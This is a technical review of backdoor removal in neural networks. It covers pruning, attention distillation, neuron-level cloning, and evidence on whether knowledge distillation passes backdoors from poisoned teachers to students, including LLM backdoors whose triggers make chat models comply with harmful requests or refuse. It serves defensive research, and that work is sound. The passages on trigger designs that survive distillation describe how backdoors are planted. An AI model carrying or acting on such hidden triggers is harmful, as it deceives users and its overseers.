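# Removing backdoors by choosing which neurons to copy from a possibly poisoned model

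## Backdoored models and the defender's options

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine learning model and activates with a particular signal in the input, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model behaves normally. The threat exists because many people use models they did not train. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) cites an industry survey in which 48.1% of participants used weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from third parties. Someone who distrusts such a model can discard it and train another, which is expensive, or try to repair it. One family of repairs builds a new model by copying only the neurons or weights that matter on ordinary inputs, in the hope of leaving out those that respond to the trigger.

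Road signs are the usual illustration. Xu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *MEDIC*, show a classifier that answers "stop sign" when a right-turn sign has a yellow polygon stamped on it. The polygon is the trigger, and the planted link from polygon to "stop sign" is the backdoor. Two numbers describe such a model. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, unstamped signs that it labels correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of stamped signs that it labels as the attacker wants. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write both as probabilities over test images:

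$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[f(x) = y], \qquad \text{ASR} = \Pr[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}}]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ an image, $y$ its true label and $T$ the operation that applies the trigger. Dunnett and colleagues exclude images of the target class from the ASR, since classifying a stamped stop sign as "stop sign" doesn't show whether the trigger had any effect. A low ASR does not mean that the repaired model classifies stamped signs correctly, because calling the stamped right-turn sign a speed limit still counts as a failed attack.

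A good backdoor barely changes a model's accuracy on clean inputs, so ordinary testing does not expose it. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a detector for US traffic signs that misread 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained without the backdoor. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

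### What the attacker controls and what the defender has

An attacker can add images stamped with a trigger to the training data, edit a finished model before release, or publish a poisoned general-purpose model for others to build on. Most work on repair assumes an attacker who ran the whole training process. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) also allows the attacker to set weights by hand. The only thing hidden from this attacker is the data that the user holds back for testing.

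The defender has the weights and can run the model, inspect its internal workings and retrain it, but has no example of the trigger and does not know the attacker's target class. Most later work also assumes that the defender cannot access the original training data. Instead, the defender has a clean set, a small collection of trusted images without triggers, perhaps 1 to 10% of the size of the original training set. For CIFAR-10, a benchmark with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, 5% is 2,500 images. Dunnett and colleagues compared sixteen repair methods, using as few as two images per class. Across 122,236 experiments, the results varied considerably with the setting, and most of the newer methods did not substantially improve on two influential early ones.

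The defender often does not know whether the model has a backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "blind" removal for treating a model without checking it first. Because the model may be clean, the treatment must not reduce its accuracy on clean inputs by much.

### Some terms

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function; the result is the neuron's activation. The most common function, ReLU, turns every negative sum into zero, so a neuron's activation can be zero for a given image. In a convolutional network, the standard type in this literature, a small set of weights called a filter slides across the image, and the grid of activations it produces is a channel. In papers on pruning,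 "neuron" usually means a whole channel, whereas Xu and colleagues count each element of the grid as a separate neuron.

Training lowers the loss, a measure of the model's error, by repeatedly changing each weight by a small step. The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes, and it determines which direction of step reduces the loss. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small dataset. Pruning deletes neurons, and engineers first used it to reduce the computation needed to run networks. In knowledge distillation, one network, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs or internal signals of another, the teacher.

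### Fine-Pruning: deleting the quiet neurons

The first idea for a repair came from locating the backdoor within the network. Gu and colleagues averaged the activations in the last convolutional layer of a backdoored traffic-sign network, separately for clean images and images stamped with the trigger. They found three groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present.

A second experiment linked these neurons to the attack. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of the US network on clean Swedish signs, as a customer who had downloaded it might. The retrained detector scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, so the backdoor had partly survived. When they multiplied the weights feeding the suspicious neurons by 20 before retraining, accuracy on triggered signs dropped to 45.1%. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%, which suggests that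 the neurons also responded somewhat to ordinary signs.

Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern in a face recogniser and a speech recogniser. They reasoned that a network able to learn a secret second task without getting worse at the first must have spare capacity, and that the backdoor occupies it. The neurons to suspect are then those that lie dormant on clean inputs. Their defence has four steps:

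1. Run clean images through the model and record the average activation of each channel in the last convolutional layer.
2. Delete the channel with the lowest average, measure clean accuracy, and go on to the next lowest.
3. Stop when clean accuracy drops below a threshold chosen in advance.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data to recover the lost accuracy.

The procedure deletes channels in roughly three phases. It first deletes channels that respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, and nothing changes. It then deletes channels that respond only to the trigger, and the attack success rate (ASR) collapses while clean accuracy holds. Finally, it reaches channels that clean inputs use, accuracy drops, and the deletions stop. In the experiments, the ASR collapsed once 68 to 82% of the channels were deleted. The defender cannot measure the ASR without the trigger, so clean accuracy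 is the only available signal for when to stop.

Fine-tuning on clean images without pruning first leaves silent neurons as the attacker made them. A silent neuron contributes nothing to the output, so a small change to its weights does not alter the loss, and its gradient is zero. Liu and colleagues measured the following attack success rates, in per cent. For pruning alone, they stopped once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%.

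| Task | No defence | Pruning alone | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Speech recognition | 77 | 13 | 44 | 2 |
| Traffic signs | 99 | 35 | 92 | 29 |

Fine-Pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, and raised it slightly on traffic signs. The 29% attack success rate that remained on traffic signs overstates the backdoor's remaining effect, because any wrong label counted as a success in that attack.

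The speech and traffic-sign results fit the argument about gradients. The face result fits it less well, because fine-tuning alone removed that backdoor completely, even though the face network had clearly visible trigger-only neurons. The argument covers only the weights into and out of a silent neuron. Fine-tuning still changes the surrounding weights, which may be enough to break some backdoors.

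A more serious difficulty is that the method works only if the real task and the backdoor use different neurons. Dunnett and colleagues cite later measurements showing that most filters' activations shift at least a little when the trigger appears, and that the filters do not fall into two distinct clusters. An attacker who expects pruning can also deliberately make the task and the backdoor share neurons. Xu and colleagues object that a neuron may matter for both benign and poisoned inputs, in which case deleting it removes part of the model's real ability.

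This overlap can weaken Fine-Pruning. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) tested the method against six attacks on a small network. The average ASR was 67.00% after Fine-Pruning and 37.36% after plain fine-tuning on the same clean data. They suspect that the network's last convolutional layer has so few channels that most of them do both jobs. Enlarging the clean set from 5% to 20% of the training data barely helped Fine-Pruning.

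### Neural Attention Distillation: a cleaner copy as teacher

Li and colleagues proposed Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), which repairs a model without deleting any part of it. NAD first fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on the clean set, then freezes the copy's weights and uses it as the teacher. The student is the original model, which still contains the backdoor. It trains on the same clean images to label them correctly and to match the teacher's attention maps.

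An attention map condenses all the channels of a layer into one grid that is bright wherever the network responds strongly. In the version that worked best, NAD squares the activations and adds them up over the $C$ channels:

$$A(F) = \sum_{i=1}^{C} |F_i|^2$$

where $F_i$ is the $i$-th channel. For a backdoored network looking at a stamped image, the map lights up around the trigger. The student's total loss is

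$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \beta \sum_{l} \left\| \frac{A(F_l^{\text{teacher}})}{\|A(F_l^{\text{teacher}})\|_2} - \frac{A(F_l^{\text{student}})}{\|A(F_l^{\text{student}})\|_2} \right\|_2$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second compares the two maps at several depths $l$ in the network, after scaling each map to unit length so that only its pattern matters. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term.

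Merging the channels was essential. In a test on one simple attack, matching the raw activations channel by channel left the ASR at 98.44%, while matching attention maps lowered it to 3.81%. Li and colleagues explain that a trigger's effect is spread over many channels and that the sum combines it. They add that the map passes gradient to backdoor neurons even when clean images do not activate them. This second explanation can hold only for neurons that are slightly active. The derivative of a squared activation is twice the activation, so a neuron at exactly zero receives no gradient.

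With a clean set of 5%, NAD lowered the average ASR over the six attacks from 99.04% to 7.22% and clean accuracy from 83.50% to 80.83%. With 1%, the average ASR was still 35.93%. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because Li and colleagues chose a different $\beta$ for each attack, and a real defender does not know which attack was used. They suggest that defenders raise $\beta$ until clean accuracy falls below an acceptable level.

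NAD's weak point is the teacher, which is only a fine-tuned copy of the poisoned model. The student can still end up cleaner than its teacher. On a "clean-label" attack, where the poisoned training images keep their correct labels, fine-tuning alone left an ASR of 75.08%, while NAD left 9.18%. But when Li and colleagues ran the distillation for 20 epochs (passes through the clean set), the student began to overfit to the partly cleaned teacher, so they recommend stopping early.

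Xu and colleagues got a much worse result on the same kind of attack. They had trained their backdoored models on randomly altered versions of the training images, which is common practice and which they found makes a backdoor much harder to remove. The ASR was still 89.2% after fine-tuning, 95.9% after NAD and 99.6% after Fine-Pruning. They conclude that NAD's success depends on its first step, in which fine-tuning produces the teacher. Dunnett and colleagues share this concern and note that two later studies found fine-tuning alone ineffective against backdoors. Researchers still make the teacher this way. In the NAD test in *BadBone* (2026), a study of backdoors in pre-trained image networks, the teacher was made by fine-tuning the suspect network on 50,000 ImageNet photographs.

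### Starting from fresh weights

Fine-Pruning and NAD both start from weights that the attacker chose. Liu and colleagues recognised that this is dangerous because fine-tuning continues training from those weights. They could not guarantee that an attacker wouldn't choose a starting point from which training on clean data would settle on nearby weights that keep the backdoor. One remedy they considered was to add random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. They observed that with enough noise, this amounts to training a new network from random weights.

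A network trained from scratch on clean data alone would not inherit the backdoor, but the clean set is too small for it to learn the task well, so the defender has to get the missing ability from the suspect model. When Li and colleagues trained a network from scratch on 5% of CIFAR-10, it reached 61.21% accuracy, while a backdoored network of the same design reached 85.65%.

MEDIC, the method of Xu and colleagues, trains a new network with the same architecture and random initial weights to reproduce the old network's activations, with most emphasis on the neurons that matter for each clean image. *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (2024) applies a similar method to encoders, networks that turn images into general-purpose features. It also trains a student network from scratch, using a weighting scheme to select what the student learns from the poisoned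 teacher. In an experiment without that weighting or a further term that aligned the two networks' attention, the student copied the backdoor too.

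## When ordinary distillation passes a backdoor to the student

Ordinary knowledge distillation, which doesn't select neurons, is the simplest way to build a new model from a suspect one. It is enough to stop many backdoors when the student starts from fresh weights and sees only clean images.

The teacher gives every class a raw score, called a logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The usual training loss combines these probabilities with the correct labels:

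$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{class}} + \alpha\, t^2\, \mathrm{KL}\left(p^{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p^{\text{student}}\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/t}}$$

Here $L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss and $z_i$ is the logit for class $i$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero when they agree. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much the student relies on the teacher. Raising the temperature $t$ flattens the probabilities, so the student also learns how the teacher ranks the unlikely classes, such as dog above truck for a particular image of a cat.

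The teacher affects this loss only through its outputs on the distillation images. If a backdoored teacher and a clean teacher gave identical outputs on all of those images, students trained from them with the same starting weights and the same procedure would end up identical, so the backdoor could not have passed to the student. A student can therefore inherit a backdoor only if the backdoor changes the teacher's outputs on some of the distillation images.

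Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested ten attacks on CIFAR-10 in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*. Every teacher had an ASR above 94%. They distilled each one into a smaller student using 10,000 clean images, a fifth of the training set. The students' ASRs ranged from 0 to 17.8%, with eight of the ten below 10%. Even these figures may overstate what the students inherited, since a student that misclassifies a quarter of clean images will sometimes pick the target class by mistake.

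The students' accuracy on clean images was 13 to 22 percentage points below their teachers'. Their smaller size explains only part of this gap, because a student of the same design reached 89.1% in another of the experiments. A defender with few clean images therefore has a reason to copy more than the teacher's outputs, even when copying only the outputs would not pass on the backdoor.

### Distillation without clean data

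Hong and colleagues focused mainly on users who have no clean images and so rely on "data-free" distillation, which gets its training images from another source. They tested two methods that synthesise images and one that cuts patches from a single large picture. Each method passed on between three and eight of the ten backdoors with an attack success rate (ASR) above 90%. With one of the synthetic methods, Zero-Shot Knowledge Transfer (ZSKT), a grid-shaped trigger had an ASR of 96.9% in the student, compared with 4.3% after distillation on clean images.

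ZSKT trains a generator to produce images on which the teacher's and student's outputs differ. Triggered images meet this goal because the teacher gives them the attacker's label and the student does not. The generator can therefore produce something like the trigger, and the student then learns the teacher's response to it.

This explanation does not cover the patches, since the teacher does not help produce them. Hong and colleagues conclude that the teacher's probabilities can carry a backdoor even on trigger-free images. Their evidence for this is weaker, because they also note that one of the triggers resembles random noise, which cropping and altering a picture may reproduce by chance. Some patches may therefore have set off the backdoor.

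Their defence, Anti-Backdoor Data-Free KD (ABD), has two parts. First, ABD makes copies of the teacher and shuffles the channels in their last few layers. Predictions on ordinary images depend on many channels, so shuffling ruins most of them, but it often leaves intact a backdoor that depends on only a few. An image that keeps its label after shuffling is therefore suspicious. ABD steers the generator away from such images or, if the images are fixed, gives them less weight in the loss. Late in training, ABD also searches for one small change to the input that alters the student's outputs on many images, and trains the student to ignore it.

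On ZSKT, ABD lowered the grid trigger's ASR from 96.9% to 0.7% and reduced clean accuracy by 3.6 points. It was less effective against a watermark trigger, lowering the ASR from 93.9% to 22.5%. The shuffling step depends on the backdoor occupying few channels, an assumption close to Fine-Pruning's. When this step was tested alone, with no check on whether a particular shuffle worked, the watermark's ASR was still 57.0%.

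### Triggers that occur in clean data

Clean images offer less protection if some of them already contain the trigger. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack on image models whose trigger is a property many ordinary images have, such as a spatial or frequency pattern. A trusted clean set then includes images that set off the backdoor, and the student trains on the teacher's answers to them. This backdoor consistently survived distillation on clean data, while artificial triggers that worked on the teacher largely failed on the student.

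Text gives an attacker similar opportunities, because a trigger can consist of ordinary words. A language model's logits are the scores it assigns to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled language models by training students to match these logits. Unlike the image students, these students had already been trained before distillation.

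De Muri and colleagues began with six earlier backdoors that make a safety-trained chat model comply with harmful requests. They distilled each Llama 2 teacher into a clean Llama 2 model on Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions. The students' ASRs were between 0.7% and 5.7%, close to the rates at which they complied without a trigger. Five of the six teachers had ASRs of only 10 to 37%, so their students had little backdoor behavior to inherit. The sixth case is more informative because the teacher complied with 93.3% of triggered requests and its student with 2.0%. De Muri and colleagues think the backdoors failed to transfer because the triggers were rare, with tokens that appeared in at most about 1% of Alpaca's instructions.

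They then tested triggers made of several words that are common in the distillation data but rarely appear together, so the teacher's answers look normal during distillation. But a single word from the trigger slightly shifts the teacher's logits towards the attacker's behaviour, and the student trains on thousands of such cases. A Llama 3 student distilled on Alpaca complied with 23.9% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and 1.9% when it was not. For a backdoor that makes the model answer in French, the figures were 62.8% and 1.9%.

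To check this explanation, De Muri and colleagues removed every instruction that contained any of the trigger words, then put these instructions back in stages. The backdoor transferred more strongly as they restored more instructions. Most of the effect came from instructions with exactly one of the trigger words.

Some of the high attack success rates in the study do not show that a student inherited the trigger. A Qwen student complied with 63.3% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, but also with 45.3% of those that did not. A Mistral student complied with 20.7% with the trigger and 21.1% without it, so the trigger did not raise its compliance.

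### Backdoors that alter the teacher's clean outputs

A backdoor can also affect the teacher's answers to images that contain no part of the trigger. In *BackWeak*, Wang and Zhao (2025) implanted backdoors by fine-tuning a clean CIFAR-10 classifier. They then distilled the backdoored classifier into a smaller network of a different design, using clean images that the attacker had not used. Some students were trained to match the teacher's outputs, some its internal features, and some the relations it computes between images. Whether the backdoor transferred depended on one fine-tuning setting. The table gives ASRs in per cent for three values of that setting.

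| Fine-tuning setting | Teacher | Student matching outputs | Student matching features | Student matching relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100.00 | 3.64 | 4.06 | 4.33 |
| B | 100.00 | 33.52 | 13.43 | 7.89 |
| C | 99.87 | 97.43 | 98.67 | 98.53 |

The teacher's ASR barely predicts whether its student will inherit the backdoor. Wang and Zhao suggest that under setting A the teacher learns the trigger as a separate rule, which hardly changes its outputs on clean images, while under setting C the link between trigger and target class becomes mixed with the features used for ordinary classification. The link then slightly shifts the teacher's probabilities on clean images, and the student learns this shift.

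Two further experiments fit this account. With setting C, the student's ASR was 21.09% at a temperature of 1 and 96.00% at a temperature of 3, which gives more weight to small differences among unlikely classes. The ASR also rose from 18.51% to 99.49% as $\alpha$, which controls the teacher's influence, rose from 0.1 to 0.9. Clean accuracy stayed between 88 and 91% throughout, so checking it would not have revealed the backdoor.

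A trigger can also work on a student that has no backdoor, because some patterns push almost any classifier towards a chosen class. To check for this, Wang and Zhao tried their trigger on clean models, where its ASR was below 5% on CIFAR-10. They also reimplemented an earlier attack designed to survive distillation and found that its trigger alone had an ASR of 94.41% on a clean CIFAR-10 classifier. Some earlier reports of backdoors surviving distillation may therefore reflect a general weakness of image classifiers, which no copying method could be expected to remove.

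The transferable backdoor was easy to repair. When Wang and Zhao applied Neural Attention Distillation to the teacher, its ASR fell from 99.97% to 5.76%, and a student distilled from the repaired teacher had an ASR of 3.34%. The repair lowered the teacher's clean accuracy by 17 points but the student's by only four. Wang and Zhao argue that fine-tuning and attention matching erase the same subtle shifts in clean outputs that allow the backdoor to transfer.

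### Poisoned distillation data

Poisoned distillation data can harm the student even if the teacher is clean. Someone who gathers this data from the internet may collect poisoned examples.

In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) first tried ordinary poisoning, adding the trigger to images and giving them the attacker's label. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was close to 100% when the student trained only on labels and nearly zero when the student trained only on the teacher's outputs. The trigger doesn't affect a clean teacher's outputs, so they counteract the false labels.

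Ma and colleagues then added the trigger to images they had altered so that the clean teacher misclassified them as the target class. The labels and the teacher's outputs now agreed, and the ASR stayed above roughly 80% however much weight each received. They measured the ASR on images altered only by adding the trigger, so the student had learned to respond to the trigger itself. The ASR was still about 75% when they poisoned only 10% of one class, or 1% of the whole training set. They tested one pair of classes on CIFAR-10, and the attack works only if the attacker can predict the teacher's outputs. Still, the result means that the source of the clean set matters as much to a defender as the source of the model.

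When the teacher is backdoored and the training data contains triggered prompts, the student could learn the backdoor from either. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) separated these two sources in *Inherited or Learned?*. Their teachers were Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with a backdoor that makes them refuse requests containing a short nonsense string. They trained smaller students from the same families on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the string. "Distilled" students learned from the teacher's text and logits, and "text-only" students learned from its text alone. "No-teacher" students learned from human-written answers to the clean prompts and the attacker's refusal on the triggered ones.

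A model that refuses whenever it meets an odd string would have a high ASR without having learned the trigger. Sumit and colleagues therefore measured selectivity:

$$S = A - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6} C_j$$

$A$ is the refusal rate with the exact trigger, and $C_j$ is the rate with the $j$-th of six other strings of the same length. A value near 1 means the model refuses when given the exact trigger but not when given the other strings. The values below are for triggers at the end of the prompt, and a dash marks an untested combination.

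| Family | Teacher | Distilled | Text-only | No teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.005 | 0.513 | 0.398 | 0.013 |
| Llama | 0.294 | 0.910 | – | 0.886 |
| Gemma | 0.866 | 0.805 | – | 0.771 |

The Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor from the 150 examples, and the teacher added little. Only the Qwen student, the smallest of the three, needed a teacher to learn it. After distillation, it was also far more selective than its teacher, which refused in response to 99% of the wrong strings.

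The teacher mattered more when the string appeared at random positions. The distilled Gemma student then had a selectivity of 0.537, compared with 0.098 without a teacher. For Llama, the values were 0.190 and 0.030. The Qwen student did not learn to distinguish the trigger with or without a teacher.

Removing all triggered prompts brought selectivity to within 0.004 of zero in every family. This supports De Muri and colleagues' finding that backdoors with rare triggers pass to the student only if the triggers appear during distillation. But selectivity counts only refusals in the attacker's exact words, so it would miss refusals the student had learned to word differently.

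### How the risk depends on what the student copies

A student can learn from the teacher's text, logits, internal activations or weights. Each gives more access to the teacher than the one before, so we might expect the risk of passing on a backdoor to grow in the same order. The evidence for this is clearest between text and logits.

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared students that learned from a backdoored teacher's text with students that learned from its logits. The distillation data was either general questions or number sequences, with no backdoor examples. The teachers refused at least 98.5% of triggered requests. Averaged over four students and four triggers, the students that learned from text refused 1.72% of triggered requests, slightly less than the 2.19% for the same models before distillation. Those that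 learned from logits refused 20.47%. The highest rate was 85.5%, for a Gemma student with a trigger made of common words. Without the trigger, that student refused 4% of requests.

Logits show how close the teacher came to giving a different answer, and the teacher's text output leaves this information out. Text can still pass on other properties of the teacher. Mansurov and colleagues trained teachers on a science-question benchmark, then trained a small student only on the teachers' answers to unrelated questions. The student's score on the benchmark rose from 50.00% to 57.25%.

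The 85.5% figure needs some caution. Mansurov and colleagues ran most configurations only once, and this student started from the same base model as its teacher. Shared starting weights cannot fully explain the result, since a smaller Gemma student with different starting weights refused 56.5% of triggered requests. No student reproduced the attacker's exact refusal. A language model judge counted paraphrases, including replies that the student did not understand the question, and the inserted trigger words had made many of the prompts ungrammatical. The original models answered such prompts, so distillation clearly changed the students' behavior, but without control strings it is hard to tell whether they learned the trigger or became more likely to refuse odd prompts in general.

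Rare triggers also had some effect on students trained on the teacher's logits. After distillation on general questions, the larger Gemma student refused 41.5 to 46.0% of requests with such triggers, whereas the Llama 2 students of De Muri and colleagues had ASRs below 6%. One possible reason is that safety-trained models refuse readily, while the backdoors in the Llama 2 study had to overcome safety training.

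Learning from the teacher's text is much less safe when some prompts contain the trigger. In Sumit and colleagues' Qwen experiment, where the backdoor causes refusals, the student trained only on text refused 62% of triggered requests, and the student that also used logits refused 95%.

Matching internal activations is not consistently riskier than matching logits. On a 50-class subset of the ImageNet photographs, Wang and Zhao found ASRs of 92 to 99% in three students that matched features, and 70 to 81% in those that matched outputs. On CIFAR-10 the two methods gave similar results, and under setting B matching features transmitted less of the backdoor than matching outputs did. The amount that transfers depends on which activations the student matches and how closely, and a student that matches every neuron with equal weight can inherit the backdoor. Copying weights is a more direct risk,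 because a student that starts with all of the teacher's weights has the backdoor before training begins.

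## Copying a model neuron by neuron

The student in MEDIC is a clone with the teacher's architecture, so every neuron in the teacher has a counterpart at the same position, which would not be true of a smaller student. Training pushes each pair towards the same activation on the same clean image. Separately trained networks of the same design would not line up, because a network works equally well with its channels in a different order. Matching the neurons in pairs makes the clone follow the teacher's order. Xu and colleagues consider this alignment critical and note that Fine-Pruning changes the structure by deleting channels.

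They compare cloning to solving equations. The clone's weights are the unknowns, and each teacher activation on each clean image supplies one equation. Their CIFAR-10 network is a small Wide ResNet with ten logits, so matching only the logits on 2,500 clean images gives 25,000 equations for about 175,000 weights. The first convolutional layer alone has 16,384 activations per image. A typical filter in the next layer has 144 weights and operates at 1,024 positions in the image. If its inputs already match the teacher's, one image supplies 1,024 equations for those 144 unknowns. Neighbouring positions look alike, so many equations are nearly repeated, but they still constrain the weights far more tightly than ten logits do.

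### The cloning loss

The cloning loss adds up the mismatches over all $m$ neurons:

$$L_{\text{clone}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i(x)\left(\frac{f_i^*(x) - f_i^c(x)}{\sigma_i}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $x$ is a clean image and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over such images. The teacher's $i$-th neuron has activation $f_i^*(x)$, with standard deviation $\sigma_i$ across clean images, and its counterpart in the clone has activation $f_i^c(x)$. The nonnegative importance weight $w_i(x)$ sets how much neuron $i$ counts for image $x$. MEDIC computes it from the neuron's activation and its influence on the output. Setting $w_i(x) = 1/m$ for every neuron gives unselective cloning.

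Dividing by $\sigma_i$ puts all neurons on the same scale. Suppose one neuron's activations have a standard deviation of 10 and another's 0.1, and the clone misses both by one standard deviation. Without the division, the squared errors are 100 and 0.01, so almost all of the training would go toward matching the first neuron. Xu and colleagues report that such differences in range make it hard for training to converge.

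As a side effect, the division makes a neuron that barely varies on clean images count as much as one that varies a lot when cloning is unselective. MEDIC also uses the outputs of convolutional and normalisation layers, before ReLU turns negative values into zero. A trigger neuron that outputs only zeros after ReLU on clean images can therefore still give the clone a varying signal to match.

### Training the clone

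The procedure needs only the teacher and the clean set:

1. Create a network with the teacher's architecture and random weights.
2. Run the clean set through the teacher and record the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's activation.
3. Draw a batch of clean images and compute the importance weights for each image.
4. Run the batch through both networks and compute the total loss, $L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda L_{\text{clone}}$, with cross-entropy as the classification loss.
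5. Update the clone's weights to reduce this loss, leave the teacher unchanged, and return to step 3.

In the main experiments, MEDIC matches the outputs of convolutional, normalisation and fully connected layers, since these contain the learnable weights. The constant $\lambda$ is 10. Training lasts 60 epochs with an initial learning rate of 0.01 and uses Adam, a common form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. With 2,500 images, 60 epochs take as much computation as three passes through the full CIFAR-10 training set. Xu and colleagues report that a repair usually takes 15 minutes. The example command in their released code uses the same values but lists only convolutional and normalisation layers, so with that command the final layer appears to learn from the labels alone.

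Matching individual neurons is harder in networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. When Xu and colleagues cloned VGG, an older image network with dropout layers, training had difficulty converging, so they removed those layers.

On a CIFAR-10 model with a clean-label backdoor, a larger $\lambda$ raised both the clone's clean accuracy and its ASR. Increasing the sharpness $\tau$, which concentrates the importance weights on fewer neurons, lowered the ASR, and raising both settings together gave the best results. A defender would have only clean accuracy to guide the choice of $\lambda$, and so would tend to choose values that preserve more of the backdoor.

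The value 10 is also specific to how MEDIC scales its loss. *A Controlled Study of Feature-Based Knowledge Distillation Across Student Designs* (2026) found that how a feature-matching loss sums or averages its terms can change its size by orders of magnitude. The same constant can therefore produce strong matching in one set-up and almost none in another.

### The argument that cloning needs less data

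Xu and colleagues give a theoretical reason why matching internal activations should need fewer images than matching logits. They study the regret, which is how much higher the copy's loss is than the teacher's on new clean images. Their loss is 0 when the correct class wins by a comfortable margin, 1 when it loses, and in between when it wins narrowly. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $n$ clean images,

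$$\text{regret} \le \text{regret on the clean set} + 2\hat{R}(\mathcal{L}) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Cloning and distillation both fit a small clean set easily, so their regret on it is close to zero. The last term depends only on $n$ and $\delta$. The comparison therefore depends on $\hat{R}(\mathcal{L})$, the Rademacher complexity of the family $\mathcal{L}$ of loss differences that a training method can produce.

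Rademacher complexity measures how well a family of functions can fit random noise. Toss a coin for each clean image $x_j$, and set $r_j$ to $+1$ for heads and $-1$ for tails. The complexity of a family $\mathcal{F}$ is

$$\hat{R}(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}_{r}\left[\sup_{h \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j\, h(x_j)\right]$$

The supremum picks the function that best matches the coin tosses. The average is zero if the family contains only one fixed function, because there is no choice to make. If the family is flexible enough to match any sequence of tosses, its complexity is high and, as *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) explains, the resulting bound is uninformative.

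This quantity is hard to compute directly, so Xu and colleagues bound it with a covering number. $N(\mathcal{F}, \epsilon)$ is the smallest number of representative functions such that every function in the family lies within an average distance $\epsilon$ of one of them on the clean images. Then

$$\hat{R}(\mathcal{F}) \le B(\mathcal{F}) = \inf_{\epsilon}\left\{\epsilon + \frac{\sqrt{2}\,s}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{\log N(\mathcal{F}, \epsilon)}\right\}$$

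where $s$ is the largest root-mean-square value of any function in the family, and $\epsilon$ ranges from 0 to $s/2$. Fewer representatives mean a lower bound. The functions of interest here are differences between the copy and its teacher. When training keeps all of these differences small, a few representatives near zero can cover them.

For a student $k$ distilled from logits, Theorem 1 gives

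$$\hat{R}(\mathcal{L}^k) \le \tilde{O}(\gamma\sqrt{C})\,\max_i B(\mathcal{O}_i^k)$$

$C$ is the number of classes, $\gamma$ sets how steeply the loss changes with the margin, and $\tilde{O}$ omits constants and logarithmic factors. $\mathcal{O}_i^k$ is the family of possible differences between the student's and teacher's $i$-th logits. Distillation penalises these differences, which should make the family smaller.

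Theorem 2 adds a second route for the clone. Take a network with one hidden layer, write $g$ for its hidden activations and $H$ for the matrix that turns them into logits. The difference between the clone's logits and the teacher's then splits into two parts:

$$H^c g^c - H^* g^* = H^c\,(g^c - g^*) + (H^c - H^*)\,g^*$$

The first part comes from mismatched hidden activations and the second from mismatched final weights. Bounding each part separately gives

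$$\hat{R}(\mathcal{L}^c) \le \tilde{O}(\gamma\sqrt{C})\,\min\left[\max_i B(\mathcal{O}_i^c),\ \max_j\left(\omega\, B(\mathcal{I}_j) + \omega_\Delta\, B(\mathcal{J}_j)\right)\right]$$

$\mathcal{I}_j$ is the family of differences at hidden neuron $j$, which the cloning loss penalises directly, and $\mathcal{J}_j$ contains the teacher's activation at that neuron. The factor $\omega$ is the largest sum of absolute weights into any one of the clone's logits, and $\omega_\Delta$ is the same sum for the difference between the two final layers. Both calculations are valid, so the smaller value applies. If the clone and the distilled student have the same family of logit differences, the clone's bound cannot be higher than the student's.

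A lower complexity translates into fewer images. If the regret on the clean set is zero, solving the first inequality for $n$ shows that a target regret $\rho$ requires at most about

$$n = \frac{9\ln(2/\delta)}{2\,(\rho - 2\hat{R})^2}$$

For example, with $\rho = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a complexity of 0.05 leads to about 1,660 images, and a complexity of 0.02 leads to about 650.

### How far the bound supports the claim

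An upper bound only limits how bad a result can be, so the method with the lower bound on regret does not necessarily have the lower regret. If one method's regret is at most 0.3 and another's is at most 0.5, the second may still do better. Theorem 2 also allows a tie, because the hidden-layer route changes nothing where the logits already give the smaller of the two values.

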